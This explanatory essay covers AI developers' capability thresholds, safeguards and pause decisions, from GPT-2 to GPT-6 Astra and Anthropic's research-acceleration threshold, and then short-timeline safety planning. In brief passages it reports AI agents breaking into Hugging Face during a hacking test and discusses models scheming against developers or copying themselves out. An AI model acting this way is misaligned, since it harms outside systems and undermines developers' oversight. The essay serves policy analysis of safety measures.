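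New data may arrive before any of these dates. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks of METR's report. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI published a different measure at the beginning of December, which tracks the perplexity of its base models, or how badly they predict the next piece of text before any further training. Perplexity does not depend on how well a model has been trained for particular benchmarks, so a faster fall would be separate evidence of acceleration. It still would not show whether AI or larger budgets had caused the acceleration, or how close the models were to replacing a research staff.

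## Safeguards tied to AI capabilities, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

A company that can't forecast when its models will become dangerous can decide in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards, then test each new model for those capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted rules of this kind in 2023. OpenAI had no such rule in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and its four releases

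On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of passable English. The company withheld the full version because, as it explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a much smaller version the same day and larger ones over the next nine months.

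| Released in 2019 | Parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Outside researchers used the time to study the models. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute in California, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI looked for misuse and reported in November that it had seen some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

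Many researchers thought OpenAI had raised a false alarm. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of exaggerating the danger and of keeping academics from checking its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Withholding the model also achieved less as the months passed. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to reproduce.

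OpenAI defended the release as practice for AI developers, who it argued would sooner or later build something they should not publish at once. It had called the decision an experiment from the start, and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right for this model. Practice is a fair defence of a delay that harmed few people. The absence of misuse doesn't count heavily against that defence, because the full model was unavailable for most of the period.

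But OpenAI never stated what level of ability had made GPT-2 too risky to publish in February, or what finding would have stopped the release in November. Without a threshold, nobody could tell whether the company had been too cautious, and later developers had no rule to follow.

### The parts of a trigger

Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's developers, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since rewritten their rules several times, but the conditions that trigger safeguards still have much the same parts.

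A *threshold* is a capability that calls for a safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

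The test has to be indirect, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. Anthropic has compared how well people plan the early steps with and without the model's help. Such a test can overstate or understate the risk, because a good plan may fail in the laboratory, and a poor score may mean only that the testers didn't know how to get the model to perform at its best.

The *margin* is the distance between the result that triggers a warning and the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set it at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The *interval* is the longest allowed gap between tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, while OpenAI promised to test after every twofold increase.

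The last element is the *duty* that applies when a model reaches a threshold. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop training more capable models if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. OpenAI's first framework rated the danger in each area as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. Since a revision in April 2025, OpenAI has used only the top two ratings. *High* requires safeguards before release, and *Critical* requires them during development as well.

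OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted warning before a model reached a threshold because the model might improve itself and so become better at further improvement. The resulting gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

### Why the margin is a forecast

A trigger seems to free its owner from forecasting, but the margin has to cover all the progress that AI makes between one test and the next, and then between the alarm and the day the safeguard works. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the interval is i years, and preparing the safeguard takes s years, the margin m is wide enough only if

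g^(i + s) ≤ m

With Anthropic's original margin of six and three-month testing interval, the worst case is that a model just misses the alarm and the company doesn't test again for three months. The table shows how long the company then has to prepare the safeguard at three growth rates. Cotra's 2020 report implied the first rate, and Epoch AI's data later gave the second. The third assumes that progress is twice as fast as the second.

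| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to use up a sixfold margin | Time left after the three-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 17 months | 14 months |
| 10.7-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| 114-fold | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

With the same sixfold margin, a safeguard that takes six months to prepare would be ready eight months early at the first rate, barely in time at the second, and four and a half months late at the third. A company that writes "sixfold" into its policy is therefore predicting how fast its models will improve and how fast its engineers will work, even if the policy gives no dates.

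A company can make the prediction less important by preparing the safeguard before any alarm. The margin then has to cover only the time it takes to switch the safeguard on. But the company has to spend the money early, perhaps years before anyone needs the protection, so it again has to weigh an early start against a late one.

AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case because it reduces the warning time that every other margin provides, including those for biological weapons and hacking. If a company sets its margins and its rate of progress then doubles, the same margins provide half as much warning.

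### ASL-3 and OpenAI's High ratings

Anthropic's first important capability trigger took effect on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had concluded that no earlier model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. In one trial, people with Claude's help scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring such a weapon as people with only the internet.

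ASL-3 included *classifiers*, separate AI programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. These were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had been working on them for many months. But about a week before release, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the change at the time. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but changing a requirement just before it takes effect makes the trigger less believable.

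OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry without definite evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced OpenAI's first High rating for hacking, also as a precaution.

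None of these decisions required proof that the model was dangerous. This is the right standard when a late safeguard would be much worse than an early one, but early safeguards can also block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against misuse in hacking and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic can loosen the classifiers later, as it partly did with that release, so starting early is easier to justify than it would be for an irreversible measure.

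### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating less than seven months after its first High rating for hacking. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

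Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026), and trained or filtered the public version to refuse advanced requests.

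This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, but OpenAI now divides access by user and by ability instead of by model size. The limits also have a clearer purpose. If the testers are mainly defenders, they can look for flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. How much time they have depends on how soon another company builds one.

Limits on access don't prevent a model from causing harm before its release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The framework requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical, but OpenAI hadn't yet given any model that rating. Those safeguards help only if the rating comes before the harm. Anthropic's models had also been involved in incidents during hacking tests. After incidents like these were disclosed, Anthropic raised its estimate of the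 risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

A planner who took the High rating as the signal to start preparing for Critical would have had seven months, so measures that take a year to prepare would have been late.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

By the time OpenAI reached that level, Anthropic had dropped the strictest commitment in its policy. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the promise to stop training if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it would delay only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead.

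Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. The company also argued that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards planned for the most capable models. For example, protection against the best-resourced foreign intelligence services might need a government's help.

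The new policy replaces the pledge with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal system at least as good at finding *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target as 1 January 2027 and the company's confidence as moderate. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with the results of rewards it had offered between April and September. Target dates can work well for research like this, where the company controls the schedule, but they give no protection if the danger comes before the safety measure is ready.

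Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told Time that the change showed Anthropic moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk had not kept up with the models. He worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might not delay the arrival date much, since others would continue. Anthropic would also lose money, influence and perhaps its best staff. But this was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it binds the company when stopping would hurt it, and the original pledge had also given competitors and legislators an example to copy. The new version still separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing of the more demanding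 recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### METR's review of May 2026

The first serious test of the revised policy concerned automated research. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

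Besides its complaints about the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. More importantly, it objected that the argument dealt with AI taking over research completely and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

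So outsiders reached the right answer partly by waiting to see whether anything went wrong. A trigger can't rely on that, because it has to work beforehand. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lagged behind the technology. It states that neither it nor Anthropic's report covers Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

### When does research count as twice as fast?

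Anthropic revised its research threshold over the summer, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. A single model meets the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Even without such a model, the company meets the threshold if it doubles its earlier pace, or expects to, and AI is a plausible cause. Zinner notes that the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

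Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold. Its 2025 framework rates AI research capability as Critical if a model works as a superhuman research scientist, or if the company produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and can sustain that pace for several months. A company that doubled its pace would have met Anthropic's threshold but still be far short of OpenAI's. Neither number comes from a calculation of how fast AI can improve before people lose control of it.

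In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold and was fairly confident that AI had not caused the initial speed-up in 2025. METR, which also saw the unredacted version, used its figures to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

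In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the model's research risk as low, partly because its effect on the company's progress was "in line with current trends". If the trend itself has become twice as steep, being in line with it does not show that the risk is low.

### Cotra's reading and Anthropic's answer

Cotra had not seen METR's unredacted report when she wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold. METR's published findings on AI's share of the speed-up and on bottlenecks support her on most of the policy's conditions, but the doubling is less certain, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy takes account of the fastest extended progress, a baseline that would make the acceleration look smaller.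 On observed progress alone, the public evidence supports no more than "probably close to the threshold".

Anthropic's answer came in the documents for its sale of shares. Zinner compares three versions of the same passage:

| Filed in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
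| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". |

Anthropic based the November determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. In the first week of November, it still told investors that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, but it removed that statement from the final version. The day before that version, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

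Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his section on this assessment "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the speed of the whole company, though his irritation is understandable. The more serious complaint is about how Anthropic disclosed the determination. Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those would not have known that Anthropic had met one of its most important thresholds.

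Including expectations in the threshold was sensible, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for a clear trend in the scores will act late. But including them also makes the trigger a forecast again, and this forecast is private. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's report, and it has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Letting officials read it confidentially would address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors and still allow someone outside the company to check its reasoning.

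Better measurements would help as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often people later find errors that reviewers missed. It also proposes separate figures for safety research and capabilities research. AI might speed up safety research less, because progress in safety is harder to measure. If two companies were both moving at twice their old pace, the one whose reviewers still understood the work would be in much less danger, but Anthropic's threshold does not distinguish between them.

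### What meeting the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company plans at this point to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. The monitoring would record all critical work and use AI to look for insider threats from people or models. Zinner also lists ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether models have dangerous goals. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Five days earlier, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish had promised that the company's coming report would describe new safety and security steps.

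Some of those steps followed on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had let the company move staff to security work, where they had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

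The six weeks are the more substantial measure. The effect of the 14 days depends on how quickly one model leads to the next. If each new model helps to produce a better one in ten weeks, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by at most a fifth, and by less in practice, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would roughly double the cycle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation to set speed limits on self-improvement for the whole industry, so no company would have to slow down alone.

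## AI safety plans written for a deadline of a few years

Anthropic's six-week delay will help only if its staff can finish something useful in that time. Much safety work takes years, so people who expect dangerous AI soon have to decide what to leave undone. A *short-timeline plan* makes sense only if dangerous AI is at most a few years away. In 2023, OpenAI built a research team around a near date. In 2025, a safety researcher wrote a plan for 2027, and a careers charity changed its strategy because general AI might arrive by 2030.

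### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of *aligning* superintelligence, which means getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such AI could arrive before the end of the decade, and the company did not know how to control it. Jan Leike, who led the new team with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would have had two and a half years to apply its results if superintelligence came at the end of 2029, but almost no time on the forecasts of November 2026.

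Four years is short for a problem that nobody knows how to solve, so the team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast computing power to let it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI brought in researchers from its existing alignment team and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The promised amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the team's share would fall to little more than 1% of the total by mid-2027.

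The team never received even that, according to half a dozen unnamed people who knew its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI's managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

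Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. The team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but a lack of computing power had held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to improve its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

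The team's end does not show that 2027 was the wrong deadline, because the four-year plan depended on a budget that OpenAI reconsidered every three months and on Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources say he lost that influence after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though one said the shortages had begun earlier.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it expected general AI by 2027 and would not delay more than three months for safety. He complained that no company had published a detailed answer, and offered his own rough one. His median date for AI that could replace a top researcher was 2027. He thought people with later medians should still give 2027 more than a 10% chance, and therefore needed a plan.

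Hobbhahn set two minimum aims. The company had to protect its models well enough that nobody could steal them and they could not copy themselves to outside computers. It also had to make sure that the first AI able to speed up research greatly was not *scheming* (secretly working against its developers), or at least that any scheming would fail. That AI could then do the safety research that people had no time for. To meet these aims, he wanted companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and use safeguards that would work even if a model was scheming.

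He kept this list short by leaving out anything that might not be ready. He assumed no breakthrough in understanding how models work inside, no major treaty and no important new law in the United States or Britain. He compared the plan to giving a car brakes without yet considering seatbelts or airbags. To keep the reasoning readable, he would have companies accept up to double the running costs in ordinary use and five times the costs in high-stakes use. He admitted that a company that won't wait more than three months might not accept those costs either.

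The plan was a proposal with no staff or budget, so it has no results of its own to judge. Some of its assumptions have held up. Anthropic's delay, for example, is so far well within the three-month limit. The expectation that AI would reliably do two-to-four-hour engineering tasks in 2025 was right at a 50% success rate but much too early at 80%, judging by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Models' reasoning may not stay readable. According to a post of 5 October listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Rob Wiblin, one of the charity's podcast hosts, thinks OpenAI's models are "becoming unmonitorable".

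### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people choose careers that do a lot of good, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while also advising on many others. In early 2025 it decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. It explained in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that general AI by 2030 was plausible, that few people were working on the risks, and that laws and customs could still be influenced.

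To make room, the charity gave up almost all research into careers outside AI and did less to build the wider effective altruism movement. It kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but with stricter criteria for including them. It acknowledged that the areas it neglected would suffer and that it was "taking a bet" that might fail.

The expectation of early AI had already affected one of 80,000 Hours' programmes. In 2021 the charity had stopped headhunting (finding candidates for particular jobs) because early data suggested that giving advice was more cost-effective. It started again in 2023, partly because filling a job does good sooner than advising a student. By mid-2025, 491 searches had led to 24 appointments that the charity knew of and believed it had influenced. Automation cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. A few months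 later the charity moved effort back to searches led by people because it thought a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones.

Other results are encouraging but hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours' first long video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, had 5.1 million views by the charity's 2025 review. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that about 181 more people found new positions through its job board, but also that weaker applicants increased. The board still lists jobs outside AI, so the change of strategy did not produce all of these placements. 80,000 Hours warned that its 2025 review was more positive than a longer one would have been. Even accurate counts of views and jobs would not measure how much safer AI had become.

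The charity said it would look for signs that the strategy was wrong, but did not say what those signs might be. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called untanglerfish asked it to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if, for example, AI failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. This request is sensible because the charity would lose little by naming the conditions in advance, and doing so would make them harder to dismiss later.

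Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, says she used to answer "maybe" when people doing other good work asked whether they should switch to AI safety, but now tells them to switch. She thinks humanity could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she admits there may be more time. If there is, other causes will have lost people who were, in her example, saving children's lives.

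### The argument for acting as if time is short

Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to come soon may still have good reason to prepare for that possibility. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that people were probably doing too little about it. Only those already working on the problem could help if AI came soon, while many more people would have time to help if it came later.

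The argument for preparing for an early arrival has three premises: few people are doing it, extra effort makes more difference in that case, and people can change their plans if they turn out to have more time. Suppose that 1,000 people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes late, and that an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of others. An extra person then contributes ten times as much in the early case. Preparing for that case is slightly better even if its probability is only 10%, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1.

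The argument for planning around an early arrival assumes that few people are preparing for one, so it weakens as it persuades more people. The assumption was more plausible in 2015 than it is today, when many people in AI safety plan for an early arrival. Work that pays off in the 2040s may now be more neglected.

Extra effort counts for more only if people can do something useful in the time left. If a safeguard needs 5,000 people and only 1,000 are available, adding one more makes no difference. Training researchers is also nearly useless if advanced AI will arrive in two years, even if few people are doing it.

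In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that choosing a direction, improving skills and attracting people are best done early, because they make later work more productive. Direct work on a particular danger is often better done later, when it is clearer what the work requires. He recommended doing more of the preparatory work for about a decade, then shifting towards direct work. On that schedule, the shift should already have begun. For anyone who expects AI in 2027, recruiting makes sense only if recruits can start almost immediately.

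### A fast project against a slow one

Whether people can correct the mistake is usually the most important premise. Suppose a team has to choose between two projects. The fast one is worth 4 if AI arrives soon and 1 if it arrives late. The slow one is worth 0 if AI arrives soon, because it would be unfinished, and 5 if it arrives late. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the fast project is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and the slow one 5(1 − p), so the two are equal when p is one half.

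If a milestone raises p from 10% to 31%, as in the worked example of Bayes' rule, the fast project's value rises from 1.3 to 1.9 and the slow one's falls from 4.5 to about 3.5, so the team should stay with the slow project. The same rise justified starting the three-year safeguard because the loss from starting that early was only 1. That loss would have been much larger if the planner had needed to abandon the slow project.

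This treats the choice as final. Suppose instead that a team can start with the fast project, switch to the slow one if AI has not arrived, and still get part of the slow project's value. If that part is r, starting with the fast project is better when p is greater than (4 − r)/(8 − r).

| Value left in the slow project after a late start | Chance of early arrival above which the fast project should come first |
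|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | any chance at all |

At 31%, the team should do the fast project first if it can later recover 3 of the slow project's 5 points, but not if it can recover only 1.5. The team therefore needs to know what it would lose by starting the slow project late. Little is lost by delaying work on a research question that will still be open in three years. Delaying a training programme that long means losing three years of graduates, and the programme may be impossible to restart if the experienced teachers have left by then.

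Credibility and money also affect r. Suppose a charity tells its donors that 2027 is the decisive year, and half of them stop listening when nothing happens. If this cuts what the slow project can later achieve from 3 to 1.5, the fast project is no longer the right choice at 31%. A group that has spent its reserves by then may be unable to start the slow project.

Irreversible choices can do more harm than a late start. If the fast project does damage when AI arrives late, making it worth −1 instead of 1, the threshold in the third row rises from 20% to 43%. A rushed, badly designed law that later governments can't easily repeal might do this kind of damage. Hobbhahn's plan carries less of this risk, because better security and monitoring would still be useful if AI came in 2040.

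### When to use a pause

A pause is also less useful at the wrong time. The leading company or country can stop for only so long before a rival catches up, so pausing for a year too early leaves a year less to pause later. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows a company from AI that automates all its programming to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as his own estimates.

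The model separates two dangers. *State hazard* is the danger of operating the current model, and it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Safety research reduces both. The danger per month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k the step hazard for each unit of progress, v the speed of progress, and S the safety knowledge gained so far. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the danger. A pause sets v to zero, so the step hazard stops while the state hazard continues.

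If development afterwards follows its original course, a pause is worthwhile when

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A the total danger still ahead, and w the danger from one more month with the current model. An early pause usually does better because the current model is not yet very dangerous and nearly all the danger is still ahead. By the end, little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and every month of waiting is risky.

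The unknown is m, the productivity of safety research. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause in which the company moves its research computing power to safety. Without a pause, the chance is 75%. Gan calculated the 15% figure, and the other figures come from applying his formula to his scenario.

| Productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumption) | Pause at the start | Pause after about 15 months |
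|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 76% |
| 0 | 76% | 87% |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, even the late pause helps a great deal. At a quarter of that productivity, the late pause is slightly worse than no pause, while the early pause still removes 19 percentage points of risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a late pause only gives a dangerous model another year to cause a catastrophe.

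The bottom left figure depends on the company resuming at its old speed. If it instead caught up by using the computing power it had gained during the pause, it would spend less time with the most dangerous models, and even an otherwise useless early pause would reduce the risk by about five points. Gan warns that the result could reverse if very fast progress makes each step more dangerous.

Waiting to pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings stop applying to later models. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to pause is just after month nine. Waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%, and either assumption alone makes almost no difference. Someone unsure of the best moment therefore has more to fear from pausing too late than too early,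 at least within these 18 months. The model does not cover a pause years before AI can automate programming.

Gan's model also can't show that a pause would work. He derived his standard productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, and he treated those rules as a one-year pause. The benefit of pausing is therefore an assumption of the model. It is more useful for showing what a regulator would have to know before making promises.

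A regulator might promise to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay no new level of capability by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Working at their fastest, they would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total, and the company has 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, the company can meet both by spending the first year on safety alone. It would then repeat its original development with all its spare computing power still on safety, leaving its customers without service for two and a half years in total.

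### The evidence dilemma

A regulator who waits to learn how productive safety research is may lose the early months in which a pause would do the most good. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared or even make protection impossible.

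The dilemma is less severe for measures that also produce evidence. The only way to learn how much safety research reduces the danger is to do some and test the results on stronger models. A government could pay for that work now and decide on a pause later. It could also require companies to report their rate of progress, so that it relies less on a heavily redacted report about Anthropic.

Governments considering a long pause still face a dilemma, because the strongest evidence that a model can escape human control would be an escape. A government that insists on such proof is choosing to act too late, even if it says it is waiting for the facts.

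### Slow plans overtaken by events

Some plans fail because they assume too much time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that the American government build up its own expertise, independent tests and better forecasts over several years. They admit that if AI company leaders are right about general AI arriving in one to four years, much of this "may be overtaken by events entirely", which they call a reason for urgency. But urgency only helps if more people or money would speed up the work. If a programme will take six years regardless, planners should ask which part would be useful after two.

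Their report, published by the research organisation RAND, also shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. The latest large survey of AI researchers it could cite was from 2023, because AI Impacts had not yet published the newer answers.

Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make planners stop assuming that advanced AI will arrive late. These include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also say that planning for the hardest scenario often produces tools that work well in easier ones. Hobbhahn's list supports this, but a team that stops training people so that it can prepare for 2027 will have fewer trained people in 2035.

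People inside AI companies face the same problem with smaller projects. In October 2026 Wiblin asked them whether their work had been "overtaken by events". According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' archive, he told them to switch to other work immediately if their current work was no longer their best chance to delay self-improving AI or prevent it from going wrong. This is good advice for someone whose project will finish in 2030 and matters only if AI arrives late. But if everyone followed it, nobody would do the work needed if AI does arrive late.

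Mowshowitz's test is that a plan must work whether AI arrives in 2027 or later. American planners in 1950 would have failed it because they aimed to be ready for a single year. A team that does only the slow project also fails, because that project achieves nothing if AI arrives soon.

One team can rarely pass the test, but a field can divide its people between fast and slow work. Suppose each project's value grows with the square root of the share of people on it, so the first few people add the most. At a 10% chance of early arrival, the best share for the fast project is about 8%. When the milestone raises that chance to 31%, the best share rises to about 24%. With 24% of its people on the fast project, the field achieves a value of almost 2 if AI arrives soon and 4.85 if it arrives late, compared with 0 and 5 if everyone does slow work. The milestone triples the share of people who should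 do fast work, but about three-quarters of the field should still do slow work.
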